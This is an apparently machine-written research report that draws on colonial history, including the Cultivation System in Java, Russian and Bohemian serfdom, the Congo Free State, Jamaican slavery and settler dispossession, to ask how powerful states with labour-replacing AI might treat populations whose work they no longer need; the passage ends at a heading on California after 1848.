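# Exploitation or Neglect: What Imperial History Suggests About How States With Advanced AI Would Treat People They Do Not Need

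## What powerful states want from weaker places

Over the past five centuries, a handful of states, most of them European, came to rule or dominate most of the world, and they treated the peoples within their reach in very different ways. In nineteenth-century Java, the Dutch made villagers grow sugar cane under the Cultivation System, which *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2018) places at the core of the Dutch colonial enterprise there. In Bechuanaland, now Botswana, the British administrator Sir Sidney Shippard told three chiefs in 1888 that Britain cared about their country only as a road to the north, according to an article in the Botswana newspaper Mmegi.

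The Dutch needed the Javanese, but in 1888 the British administrator of Bechuanaland did not think Britain had much need of the Tswana who lived there. How far did an empire's treatment of people depend on how much it needed them? And what would happen if AI and robots made the labour and purchases of whole populations worthless to the states and companies that control the machines?

In this report, a strong power is a state, or a company with state-like reach, that can impose its will on a weaker region. The English East India Company, which taxed Bengal and kept its own army, was one example. An economically irrelevant population is a people whose labour, taxes and purchases add almost nothing to a strong power's income. Much of the trouble they face arises because the land they live on may still be valuable.

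### Five outcomes, sometimes in one empire

The British Empire provides an example of every outcome that matters here. Exploitation means taking the labour or product of people the power needs, as Britain did when it taxed Indian peasants to pay for an army and an administration. Dispossession means taking land or resources and removing, confining or killing the people there because the power has no use for them. Settlers did this to Aboriginal people across much of south-eastern Australia. Neglect means claiming or influencing a place while spending almost nothing on its people, and Bechuanaland is a fair example. Withdrawal means giving up formal control of a territory, as Britain did in Aden in 1967. Support means lasting transfers to people who bring the payer little or no income. Britain still pays a large part of the public budget of St Helena, a South Atlantic island with a few thousand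 inhabitants.

The same British government, and sometimes the same ministers, treated subjects well in some places and badly in others. The explanation must lie partly in how those places differed, so a general judgment of British rule is a poor starting point.

The outcomes also overlap. Britain neglected Bechuanaland, spending little on it, but the territory became a source of migrant workers for South African mines. A place can change category when someone finds diamonds there or a canal opens nearby.

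### What there is to want

A powerful state may want a weaker place for its labour, taxes, land or minerals, or as a market for its own goods. It may also want to keep a harbour, pass or road out of an enemy's hands. Some governments have wanted colonies for prestige, and some have wanted to satisfy their consciences, or at least to avoid criticism at home.

These motives affect the inhabitants differently. A power that wants labour, taxes or sales needs living people who can work and earn, so it has a selfish reason to keep the population alive, though not to keep it free or comfortable. Mining copper or running a naval base requires only a few workers, whom the power can bring from elsewhere. A ruler can gain prestige from holding territory whoever lives there, but a reputation for good government depends on how the subjects fare. Conscience is the only one of these motives that gives a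 power a reason to look after people who are of no use to it.

Britain's motive in Bechuanaland was almost entirely military. Mmegi quotes the scholar Mogalakwe as saying that Britain "protected" the territory for strategic military interests and not for the sake of its people. After General Warren expelled the Boers (settlers of Dutch descent who had moved in from the south), he pressed London to extend the protectorate to the Zambezi river. London refused, partly because the extension would have entangled Britain with the Ndebele state to the north-east. The land beyond the existing border had some value as a corridor, but the government did not think it worth a conflict with a well-armed neighbour.

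### A simple accounting

Six letters make these comparisons easier to follow. They are this reference's own device and come from no historian or economist.

- L is the gain from the people's labour, taxes and purchases.
- R is the value of the place itself: land, minerals, position.
- C is the cost of governing the people.
- D is the cost of removing them, including their resistance and any penalties from outside.
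- S is the cost of keeping them alive.
- W is the value the power puts on their welfare.

A strong power then faces roughly four options.

| What the power does | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Rules the people and the place | L + R − C |
| Takes only the place | R − D |
| Leaves it alone | 0 |
| Supports the people | W − S |

Exploitation is rule with a large L. The second row of the table is dispossession, and the last row is support. Withdrawal happens when the first row turns negative and the power gives up what it holds. Neglect covers both places the power leaves alone and places it keeps under its flag with a tiny C and an L close to zero.

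Ruling beats taking only the place when L + R − C is greater than R − D. R cancels, which leaves L > C − D. Valuable land therefore explains why a power comes, but not what it does with the inhabitants. That depends on how much they produce and on how the cost of governing them compares with that of getting rid of them. If removing them costs more than governing them, a purely selfish power does better to rule them even if they bring it no income.

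Suppose, for illustration, that L is 10, R is 5, C is 8 and D is 12. Ruling yields 7 and taking only the place yields −7, so the power rules and exploits. If L falls to zero and nothing else changes, ruling yields −3 and taking the place still yields −7, so the power does best to leave. It is no kinder or crueller than before, but the people no longer pay for their own government. If D then falls to 2, perhaps because the power has better weapons or the outside world has stopped objecting, taking the place yields 3, and the people who were merely unneeded are in serious danger. If D instead stayed at 12 and C fell to 1, ruling would yield 4, and the inhabitants would stay where they were under a cheap government that did nothing for them.

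W can change the answer at any of these steps, but only if it is large. If S is 4 and W is 5, support yields 1, which is better than leaving but worse than the profitable land grab. This is too crude, because a power that cares enough to feed people will usually count their expulsion as a loss too, so W should weigh against removal as well as in favour of support. The simplest way to account for that extra reluctance is to include it in D.

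The accounting makes two other questionable simplifications. First, it treats a strong power as one actor with one budget, when in practice settlers or shareholders may receive L and R while taxpayers at home cover C. An empire can hold a colony for decades at a loss to its treasury because the people who gain have influence over ministers. Second, it treats R as known, when rulers often have to guess. They have claimed deserts in case there was gold in them, or to keep a rival out, so R often represents a hoped-for gain. The letters are useful for sorting cases and asking what changed between them, but readers should not expect to assign them exact figures.

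The zero in the third row measures only what the power gets. The people the power leaves alone may live well or terribly, depending mostly on whether they still have land, herds or trade of their own.

### Whether it is worse to be unneeded

In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), the economist Joan Robinson wrote that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is "nothing compared to the misery ...". She was thinking of workers in South-East Asia and the Caribbean who sought jobs that Marxists would call exploitative. She thought their eagerness was a problem for Marx's theory of value, and she doubted that "exploitation" was the right word if people were less miserable with the job than without it. People often quote the line as a summary of Marx, as the economist Jim Devine once did before he reread the passage and decided that this was a mistake.

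Robinson and Marx also meant different things by "exploitation". According to Devine, Robinson's earlier work defined it as a wage below the value of what the worker adds to output, which happens when workers cannot easily move between employers. Marx applied the word to a whole class of people who own no means of making a living, so they must sell their labour and do more work than it takes to support them. This report's definition is looser than either and includes forced labour, which affects how much Robinson's line can prove.

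Her argument rests on choice. Workers who queue for a bad job show that their outside option, the best life they could have by refusing it, is worse. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer in Java. If Javanese villagers had preferred growing sugar for the Dutch to their alternatives, the Dutch would not have needed to compel them. Coercion is decent evidence that people would rather have been left alone. Robinson's remark holds for people who have already lost their alternatives, and Michael Denning includes that condition in a later version of it. He writes in *Wageless Life* that under capitalism "the only thing worse than being exploited is not being exploited", and specifies that this applies to people without land, tools or any other means of subsistence.

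Firmer evidence for Robinson's side also comes from Java. Dell and Olken compared villages on either side of the boundaries of the zones that supplied each sugar factory. Villages just inside a boundary had to grow cane and those just outside did not, but they were otherwise much alike, so a sharp difference at the boundary probably reflects the system itself. The villages that grew cane have more village-owned land, more schools and substantially better-educated people, both historically and today. Dell and Olken also compared the areas around the factories with plausible sites where the Dutch did not build one. In *Colonial policies can result in economic growth* (2019), the announcement of the published study, Dell reports that people near the real factories are now richer and better schooled, with more industry and public infrastructure around them.

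The finding covers places and descendants, not the effects of compulsory cane cultivation on the men and women who cut the cane. It also does not compare Java with an island the Dutch never ruled, since the villages on both sides of each line were under the same colonial government. It supports a narrower version of Robinson's thought. Dell says that colonial powers typically organised the economy to maximise their own returns, and in Java that selfish aim left behind factories and other structures that remained useful. An empire with nothing to extract from a district has no such reason to build there. The schools in Java followed from L, so a power that expects no L would need W to give it a reason to build them.

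Later writers took up the idea that whole regions, and not just individual workers, could drop out of the economy. The best known is the sociologist Manuel Castells, whose trilogy *The Information Age* (1996–98) argues that computer networks now organise the world economy. Castells writes that these networks "selectively switch on and off individuals, groups, regions, and even countries" according to their usefulness. The places they switch off make up what Castells calls the Fourth World, which covers large parts of the old Third World and the most deprived districts of rich countries.

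In *The space of flows and timeless time*, a mostly admiring review, Simon Bromley objects that Castells describes this exclusion without explaining what makes a place irrelevant, who owns what, or why production goes where it goes. He writes, "You cannot have a theory of the economy without an economics." The criticism seems right, and is a reason to split "relevance" into L and R. A district may have no customers worth reaching and no workers worth hiring but still sit on a lithium deposit. Bromley also doubts that power has moved from states and territory to the networks themselves, and points out that the means of production and destruction still count. An army can still reach a place that the networks exclude.

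The anthropologist Tania Li's *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2009) comes closest to the problem this report considers. Li writes about rural Asia, where new enclosures have pushed large numbers of people off their land and factories have not appeared to employ them. Marx's term for the unemployed, the reserve army of labour, implied that they were useful to employers, who could hire them in a boom and use them to hold wages down the rest of the time. Li argues that these people are instead a surplus population, whose labour capital does not need and whose unemployment benefits no one. Li then asks who would act to keep such people alive, and why, and answers by contrasting India with Indonesia.

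In *Surplus Populations*, Li argues against the World Bank's expectation, in its 2008 report on agriculture, that each country would sooner or later move its people from farm to factory. Highlanders who have lost their land in Sulawesi, an Indonesian island, get nothing from new manufacturing jobs in China. The world economy can have plenty of jobs in total and still have none that these people can reach. In the textbook story of development, by contrast, losing a farm is the first step toward something better.

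Some on the left object to this vocabulary. *When Exclusion Replaces Exploitation*, an essay in the online journal nonsite, argues that when writers began to describe the poor as excluded rather than exploited, they pushed the working class out of the centre of politics and helped make room for conservative efforts to restrict the welfare state. The worry is fair, because calling people superfluous gives a government a partial excuse for doing nothing. It can also hide the fact that someone is still making money from them, as the mine owners did from the men of Bechuanaland. "Economically irrelevant" is therefore a claim about one power's income at one time, and it needs checking in each case.

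### Why advanced AI raises the question again

In every case so far, some people were useless to some employers while human labour in general stayed valuable. Highlanders whom no factory in Sulawesi will hire can still look for work in Jakarta or on a plantation in Malaysia, if they can get there. Advanced AI, meaning AI and robots able to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, would reduce those other job opportunities everywhere at about the same time. The parts of L would fall together, because people who earn nothing pay little tax and buy little. R need not fall, because machines also need minerals, energy and land.

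This argument depends on AI that does not exist yet, and economists disagree about what such AI would do to wages. The argument also depends on who owns the machines, because a country with its own robots could feed its people whether or not any strong power had a use for them.

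## When rulers need workers

The Dutch needed Javanese labour and took it by force. A power that expects to need a lot of labour has a reason to keep people alive and to stop them leaving. Whether it pays them or compels them depends partly on what they could earn elsewhere. Economists and historians have argued for decades about whether labour shortages help or hurt workers.

### Free land and unfree peasants

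*The Causes of Slavery* (1969), by the economist Evsey Domar, starts by asking why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and its taxes could not support the army it needed. So the government paid its soldiers in land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. The soldiers soon had plenty of land but too few peasants. After 1552, conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left for it in large numbers. Landowners competed for the peasants who remained, and the great magnates usually outbid the soldiers. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually restricted peasants' freedom to move.

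Suppose that a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on any piece of land, needs 40 to live, and can have as much land as it can plough. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer it 100 sacks, because it can earn that on its own farm. That leaves him with nothing, so nobody can live just by owning land.

Now suppose the government gives all the land to a small class of owners. The family has to work for one of them, but it can still choose which. If one owner offers 60 sacks and keeps 40, his neighbour gains by offering 70, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 100 again. Finally, suppose the government forbids the family to leave. The bidding stops, and the owner takes 60 sacks and leaves the family 40. If he spends 10 on guards and catching runaways, he is left with 50.

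Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few people there lived on rent. Russia had plenty of land and a landowning class, so it bound its peasants. Where land is scarce, landowners and free peasants can coexist, because people without land compete for work and the owners can live on rent. Russian landowners knew that their wealth depended on their peasants. As late as the early nineteenth century, novels and other writing ranked a landowner by how many male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned his acres.

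Other governments bound their workers too. *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, by Jensen, Radu and colleagues, describes how Denmark reintroduced serfdom in 1733 to limit the movement of farmhands.

Domar did not think that free land was enough to produce serfdom. A government also had to be willing to tie peasants to the land, and he took that willingness as given because he could not explain it without help from historians and political scientists. He also admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death of 1348 made labour scarce. He guessed that the lords could not agree on what they wanted, because those who had lost most of their tenants hoped to attract tenants from other estates.

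### When scarcity frees people

Europe after the Black Death is another awkward case, like England. Labour became scarce in both the west and the east, but serfdom declined across much of western Europe and grew harsher in the east. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner took this as evidence that struggles between lords and peasants, and not population, determined what happened to serfdom.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a model in which Domar and his critics can both be right. An employer meets a worker, decides how much to spend on "guns", and then offers terms. "Guns" means guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly judges and anything else that makes refusing worse for the worker. A worker who refuses suffers the effects of the guns and then gets the outside option. Spending more on guns therefore lets the employer offer worse terms that the worker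 will still accept.

The employer pays for success because effort is hard to observe. People who work harder succeed more often, so an employer who wants more effort has to pay more often. Force reduces the size of each payment, so it is most valuable to employers who pay most often. Force and effort therefore rise together. When the price of the product goes up, the employer wants more effort and uses more force. When workers' alternatives improve, effort costs more, so the employer settles for less of it and spends less on force. As a result, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer.

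When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, which encourages force, but towns and free farms also pay more, which improves workers' outside option and discourages force. A fall in the number of workers increases coercion if and only if it directly raises the price of output by more than it raises the outside option.

Suppose a successful worker's output is worth 100 and the town wage is 50, a gap of 50. If a plague raises the value of that output to 130 and the town wage to 60, the gap grows to 70 and landlords use more force. If the town wage rises to 100 instead, the gap shrinks to 30 and they use less.

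Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly how the two halves of Europe diverged. Peasants in the west had many towns to run to, while eastern towns were fewer and weaker. Western buyers also wanted eastern farm goods, which probably kept prices high there even as the population fell. This is plausible, but their model does not test it. It also explains little about how landlords come to control the courts and the police, which was Brenner's point.

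### Counting days of forced labour

Comparing countries cannot settle the argument, because countries differ in their laws and governments as well as their populations. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, compared villages within one kingdom, Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Their data come from a 1757 tax register that lists the land, households and forced labour obligations of almost every village. Landlords supplied the figures, and a state commission visited each village to check them. Across the 11,349 villages in the study, the average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week.

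Klein and Ogilvie asked whether villages with more land per household, where labour was scarcer, owed more days of forced labour. They allowed for village size, nearby towns and differences between estates. In the three-quarters of villages with less than about 12 hectares per household, 10 per cent more land per household was associated with 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced labour. The effect was about three times as large when they also counted the work of draft animals. They suggest that oxen were harder to hide than men and that towns had less use for them. The effect faded in the villages with the most land per household, where they think serfs needed most of their labour to survive and the lord could extract no more.

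Nearby towns made no clear difference. That fits the idea that eastern towns were too weak to offer serfs a way out. If so, we cannot learn from Bohemia what happens when serfs have a good way out.

Something unrecorded might have affected both the land and the labour, so in a revised version of *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654. Farm sizes changed slowly because lords and village communities both controlled them, so the 1654 figures predict land per household in 1757 without reflecting most of what happened in between. This made the estimated effect larger. In villages with very little land per household, 10 per cent more land went with almost 4 per cent more human labour, though the effect again shrank to about zero as land grew plentiful.

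The revised study also no longer uses Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model as its framework, because the data needed to test that model across countries do not survive. The study shows that labour scarcity increased the use of force where lords already had the right to use it. The effect was fairly modest. A village with twice as much land per household as its neighbour owed perhaps a fifth more days of human labour.

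Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied Estonia, where plague made workers scarce. In 1710–12 the disease killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population, reducing it from about 400,000 to 170,000. Some estates lost nobody and others lost every serf, and contemporaries could not understand why neighbouring estates fared so differently. Raster found that neither soil, roads, crowding nor earlier labour duties predicted the deaths within a county, so the plague comes close to a natural experiment. Labour duties are also unusually easy to measure, because written agreements set out how many days each household owed in return for its land. Raster counts these days per *haken*, a unit of about six hectares.

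Estates that lost more people to the plague later demanded more work. In 1732 the average demand was about 27 days a week per haken, which several members of a household would have shared. Raster's main estimate is that an estate with losses one standard deviation above average demanded about five more days, but this is imprecise, and a simpler comparison gives about two. For two earlier plagues, in 1601–6 and 1657, the effect is in the same direction but well under one day. Raster had no direct count of deaths in those outbreaks and inferred them from changes in population. The Estonian evidence for Domar's theory therefore comes mainly from one exceptionally deadly epidemic.

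It also suggests why the serfs could not use their scarcity to get better terms. A German-speaking elite owned most of the estates, controlled entry to the towns and returned runaways to one another. Serfs were easy to identify because they spoke a different language. When the elite abolished serfdom in 1816–19, labour duties continued but people were allowed to move. Those who moved went, on average, to estates that demanded 2.3 fewer days a week per haken. They had wanted to leave for better terms before abolition, but their lords had been able to stop them.

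Employers can also respond to a shortage of workers by using more capital, which can reduce the number of workers they need. Marczinek (2026), in *Labour Scarcity and Productivity*, found that regions of Northern Europe struck by a plague outbreak in the 1710s moved into exports that used more capital and less labour. Populations recovered within four decades, but the change in trade lasted for almost a century.

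### Needed and worked to death

Rulers who need workers can force them to work, but might still have reason to keep them alive. The Congo Free State is the hardest case for that idea. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, and the colony depended on its inhabitants' labour. According to *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010), the state had little capital, and Leopold wanted local revenue to pay for his imperial projects. World demand for rubber was rising fast, and the Congo's forests had plenty of it. In 1891 the state claimed most of those forests. It leased large areas to companies in which it kept a financial interest, and villagers had to bring in rubber as a tax.

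All of Domar's conditions were present, since land was plentiful, people were few and a ruling group wanted an income without working. But the state was too thinly spread to supervise the collectors, so it and the companies relied on terror. They stationed armed sentries in the villages, set regular quotas and took hostages when a village fell short. They sent expeditions that massacred people and burned crops in villages that repeatedly fell short.

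According to the economists Lowes and Montero, the historians Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had counted the population at the start, so any total is uncertain. Roes describes a continuing controversy and calls for studies of particular regions. Even a much lower death toll would have been a disaster for a state that depended on those people's work.

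The quota system gave sentries little reason to protect the people who collected rubber. A sentry had to deliver the current quota, and the loss from a dead or fleeing collector fell mostly on whoever wanted rubber there later. To the sentry, a ruined village was easy to replace because there was another further along the river, and a company could also move on. The system began in the Equator district in 1893 and spread quickly to other rubber regions. Roes warns against explaining everything by Leopold's greed, because many people inside and outside the state used violence for reasons of their own.

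*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2020) finds that exposure to the rubber concessions did lasting damage, leading to significantly worse education, wealth and health. Dell and Olken found the opposite around the sugar factories in Java. The most likely reason for the difference is that sugar needed factories and transport, while gathering rubber in the forest needed little more than collecting posts and armed men.

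Plantation owners in the Caribbean had a stronger interest in keeping workers alive because they had paid for them, but they still let great numbers die while ships kept bringing more. Sheridan (1983) calculated that, without imports, Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year between 1700 and 1725, a rate that halves a population in less than twenty years. The rate was 3.5 per cent over the next twenty-five years, then fell to 2.7 per cent and, by the last quarter of the century, to 2.0 per cent. According to *A Tale of Two Plantations*, a comparison of Jamaica and Virginia, Jamaican planters bought more than 800,000 Africans between 1655 and 1807. Yet Higman (1986) estimated in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* that the island's whole enslaved population in 1810 was about 347,000.

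Buyers appear to have made the same calculation. In the last decades of the slave trade, ships carried 150 to 180 males for every 100 females. Planters paid more for men, whom they preferred as field workers, and children mattered less to them when they could buy adults.

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, so planters could no longer bring captives from Africa to replace enslaved people who died. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean still fell, from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, but much more slowly than before. On Higman's figures, Jamaica lost a little under half a per cent of its enslaved population a year between 1810 and 1834, compared with the 2 per cent that Sheridan calculated for the end of the eighteenth century.

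That comparison is rough because newly landed captives often died in their first years, so stopping the ships would have lowered the death rate even if the planters had changed nothing. The rate had also already been falling since about 1750, when planters could still buy replacements, and Sheridan attributes part of that decline to better living conditions.

Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, separates African-born people from those born on the island. Ward finds that the widening gap between deaths and births, which some historians had taken as a sign of worsening conditions, came mainly from the ageing of the last Africans to arrive. The island-born population was replacing itself by the late 1820s, and far more infants and small children were surviving. These children would not be productive for years, so Ward concludes that slaveholders were looking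 after their labour force for the long term.

The cost of replacing workers does not explain everything. Enslaved populations in North America grew by natural increase even though planters there could also import Africans until 1808. Morgan blames the lack of natural increase in Jamaica on poor food and the harsh routine of sugar work, made worse by disease. But Barbados also grew sugar, and its enslaved population escaped the general decline after 1807. By 1817 only about 7 per cent of the people enslaved there had been born in Africa. This suggests that an enslaved population could sustain itself even where sugar work was deadly.

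So being needed protected people as a group when replacing them would have cost their exploiter a lot. Even then, it protected the size of the group more than any individual in it. In the winter of 1831–2, when Jamaica's island-born population was already replacing itself, thousands rose against slavery in the west of the island, and the authorities reportedly killed about 500 people while suppressing the revolt.

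### When the work is worth less than the food

Domar also described how slavery could end without any moral change. Suppose a free worker produces 120 and a slave only 100, because free people work more willingly. The free wage is 90 and the slave's keep costs 40. The free worker produces 20 more but costs 50 more, so the owner keeps his slave. If the population then grows until land is scarce and the free wage falls to 50, and the difference in output stays the same, the free worker costs only 10 more. The owner now does better to free his slaves and hire them back, and they become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor".

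Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model gives a bleaker account of what happens when wages fall. If workers' alternatives get worse while the price of the product stays the same, employers use more force. As evidence, they cite earlier research by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, which found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions where people were numerous. Forced labour has also persisted even though workers are no longer scarce in most of the world. The UN's International Labour Organization counted at least 27.6 million people in forced labour in 2021, according to Raster.

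The order in which jobs disappear would therefore matter. If machines replaced most other jobs first, a worker whom one employer still wanted might have nowhere else to go, and that employer would have more reason to use force.

In the models, coercion stops when no employer wants the work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, the more effort the employer wants, the more he spends on guns, so he spends nothing when he wants none. The invented peasant family grew 100 sacks, ate 40 and cost 10 to guard. If machines reduce the value of its work to 50 sacks, the owner only breaks even by holding it captive, and below that he does better to let it go. Somebody may still hire the family while its work is worth more than the 40 sacks it eats. Below 40, nobody interested only in the return will feed it in exchange for that work. If the value of labour keeps falling after the family is freed, the family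 could soon go hungry.

Plantations already held people whose labour their owners did not need. When Britain compensated slaveholders in 1834, its officials classed about 30,000 people, 4.5 per cent of the total, as "aged, diseased, or otherwise noneffective". An owner who cared only about his accounts had no reason to feed them, so they had to depend on their own plots, their relatives, custom or the law. He did have a reason to feed the 91,000 children under six, because he expected them to work later. Infants who survived in Jamaica in the 1820s benefited from their owners' belief that they would need people to cut cane in ten or fifteen years. An owner who expected machines to do that work would have lost his financial reason to feed the children long before he lost his reason to feed their parents.

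People with their own land are less exposed, since they can eat what they grow whether or not anyone wants to hire them. They would be like the free farmers in Domar's model, as long as nobody stronger wanted the land.

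## When rulers want the land but not the people

European settlers wanted land in much of North America and Australia for farming, grazing cattle or mining gold. They were stronger than the people already living there, and most settlers had little use for those people.

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright called this relationship "nonexploitative economic oppression", in which a powerful group gains by shutting people out but never uses their labour. In *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, he explains that one group exploits another only if three conditions hold. The exploiters must be better off because the exploited are worse off, they must achieve this by keeping the exploited away from land, tools or other resources, and this exclusion must let them take the fruits of the exploited group's work. In colonial history, nonexploitative oppression usually took the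 form of dispossession.

The two relationships differ in whether the stronger side would lose or gain if the weaker people vanished. The Dutch in Java would have lost their sugar supply, while many settlers on the Ohio frontier would have gained land to farm.

Wright adds that exploited people always have some power, because they control how hard they work. Their exploiters have to pay for supervision and often find it cheaper to win some consent. People whose labour nobody wants lack this power, because they have no effort to withhold. Wright compares South Africa and North America, where European settlers took the land from its inhabitants. In South Africa, settlers relied on Africans as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later mineworkers. In North America, they did not rely on Native Americans, so when Native people resisted, settlers could pursue genocide without losing a workforce.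 Wright notes that the nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one would make no sense if applied to workers.

The contrast is somewhat oversimplified, because the two places also differed in how hard removal would have been. Most Africans in the region were farmers and herders. They were numerous, often had their own armies, and did not die from European diseases on the American scale. Settlers could hardly have removed them in 1800, decades before diamond and gold mining created demand for their labour. The San in the dry interior of the Cape hunted and gathered in small groups. Mounted parties of settlers killed many of the men and took women and children to work on farms. South Africa therefore had both outcomes, and the San's low numbers probably contributed as much to their fate as the settlers' low opinion of them as workers.

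In the accounting introduced earlier, a power that cares only about gain removes people when D, the cost of removal, is less than both R, the value of the place, and C − L, the cost of governing the people minus what they produce for it. On farmland, C must also include the value that settlers lose if the inhabitants stay, because a settler cannot plough a field that somebody else lives off. Suppose some land is worth 100 when empty and 40 with its inhabitants still hunting on it, and that officials to govern them would cost 5. C is then 60 + 5 = 65. If the inhabitants' labour brings in 10, removal pays whenever it costs less than 55. Settlers who want all of the land can therefore gain from removing even people who are cheap to govern and mildly useful.

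### Why settlers gave up on native labour

According to the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe, in *The Settler Complex* (2013), settlers generally began by trying to persuade the natives to work for them and usually gave up before long. He gives several reasons. Native workers could escape easily because friends and relatives lived all around them. Many died of diseases the settlers had brought. And it was unwise for settlers to depend on people they were trying to get rid of.

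These difficulties depended more on where people were than on who they were. Planters in Queensland shipped in Fijians to avoid relying on local Aboriginal people, while colonists in Fiji had given up on Fijians as workers and replaced them with labourers from South Asia. The founder of New Orleans, Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, advised the French crown to trade local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. He reasoned that Native people could not run away from an island, and that Africans in Louisiana would be too afraid of the surrounding Indians to run. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, moving captives an ocean away from home replaced a good outside option with a terrible one.

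So L depends partly on whom else a power can bring in to work. Settlers who could buy or transport workers could do without the people already there, and robots would be another substitute. In the American South, the government forced out some 70,000 people from five Native nations, including the Cherokee, and slaveholders brought in hundreds of thousands of Black people to work the land. Wolfe writes that enslaved people were "carefully—albeit not kindly—preserved" because they were valuable property, while Native people were in the way.

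The difference affected even how Americans counted people. Under the "one-drop rule", any African ancestor made a person Black. When officials divided up reservation land in the late nineteenth century, they measured Native ancestry in fractions, so each marriage outside the group could reduce the number of people with a claim. Australian governments took generations of Aboriginal children from their families to absorb them into white society. For this reason, *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) distinguishes the "logic of elimination" from genocide. Settlers need the native society to stop existing on that land, and they can achieve this by killing, moving or absorbing its people.

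Wolfe identifies a real pressure but does not show how strong it will be in a given place. He names exceptions, including the Andes, where the Spanish forced native people to work the mines, and the Australian cattle industry, which employed Aboriginal workers. L was high in these cases, as Wright would expect. Other peoples survived because removing them was too expensive.

### Where Europeans could survive

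Disease also kept settlers out of large parts of the world. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, collected the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops stationed abroad between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Johnson's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (2025), gives annual death rates for British soldiers ranging from 8.55 per 1,000 in New Zealand to 130 in Jamaica and 483 in Sierra Leone, compared with about 15 in Britain. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths, and they were far less dangerous to adults who had survived them as children. In Bengal and Madras, local soldiers in the British army died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000, while British soldiers there died at a rate of 70 to 170.

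Europeans knew roughly where they were likely to die, and they chose where to settle accordingly. The Pilgrims chose North America over Guyana, where more colonists died. In 1785 a British committee considered sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River but decided that the death rate would be too high even for convicts. Britain sent them to Australia instead, with terrible consequences for Aboriginal Australians.

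Acemoglu and colleagues divided 64 former colonies into four groups by how deadly they were for Europeans. By 1900, people of European descent made up, on average, 32 per cent of the population in the least deadly group and 0.5 per cent in the deadliest. The researchers' estimates imply that where Europeans' death rate was twice as high, the European share of the population was about 8 percentage points lower.

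"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" tries to explain why some former colonies are now so much richer than others. Where Europeans settled, they set up courts, elected assemblies and secure property. Where disease kept them from settling, they set up "extractive" governments designed to send wealth home. These institutions tended to last. If the death rates of early settlers affect today's incomes only through these institutions, they can be used to estimate how much institutions matter. The main estimate is that one extra point on a ten-point scale of protection against government seizure multiplies income per person by about two and a half. With Chile's institutions, Nigeria could become up to seven times richer in the long run.

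In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that population density also mattered. Europeans could force people to work or take over the existing tax system where many already lived, but where few lived, extraction was less profitable and there was room to settle. Spaniards founded Buenos Aires in 1536 and nearly starved, because they could not enslave enough of the scattered people nearby to grow their food. They moved upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, where more people lived, and enslaved them. Argentina later drew more European settlers and had little forced labour. Among the former colonies in the study, Europeans made up about 19 per cent of the population by 1900 in those with below-average density in 1500, compared with 5 per cent in the denser ones.

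The economist David Albouy argued that the highest death rates in the mortality data were too high to represent what settlers faced, and that the Latin American and much of the African data were unreliable. He also objected to mixing rates from military campaigns with rates from ordinary postings. After dropping nearly 60 per cent of the countries and adjusting for campaigns, he concluded that the death rates could no longer show whether institutions affect income. In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson agreed that some of the highest rates might be too high. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, which made their results stronger, and found that the results held even in the 28 countries Albouy had kept. They also accused him of labelling campaigns inconsistently.

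The cap is a good answer to the exaggerated rates. It does less for countries that had no measurements of their own. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned these a neighbour's rate, though they cite medical and insurance records in support. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) argues that the density figures do not properly measure how many people lived on arable land. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, objects that settler deaths explain little of the variation within Africa. In the 1930s Bechuanaland and Northern Rhodesia, now Botswana and Zambia, both had seven Europeans for every 1,000 Africans, but after independence income per person grew by more than 5 per cent a year in Botswana and fell in Zambia.

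Most of this argument concerns present-day incomes. The part that matters most for the fate of native peoples is earlier and less disputed. Europeans settled where they expected to survive and where there was room. Economists call the resulting institutions good, but settlers built them, in Johnson's words, "for themselves, not for local people". The "reversal" in *Reversal of Fortune* also describes the fortunes of places. New Zealand and North America became rich, but a large part of their native population did not survive to share in the wealth. Yellow fever and malaria kept most settlers out of West Africa, but not slave traders, who stayed on the coast and bought people.

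### California after 1848

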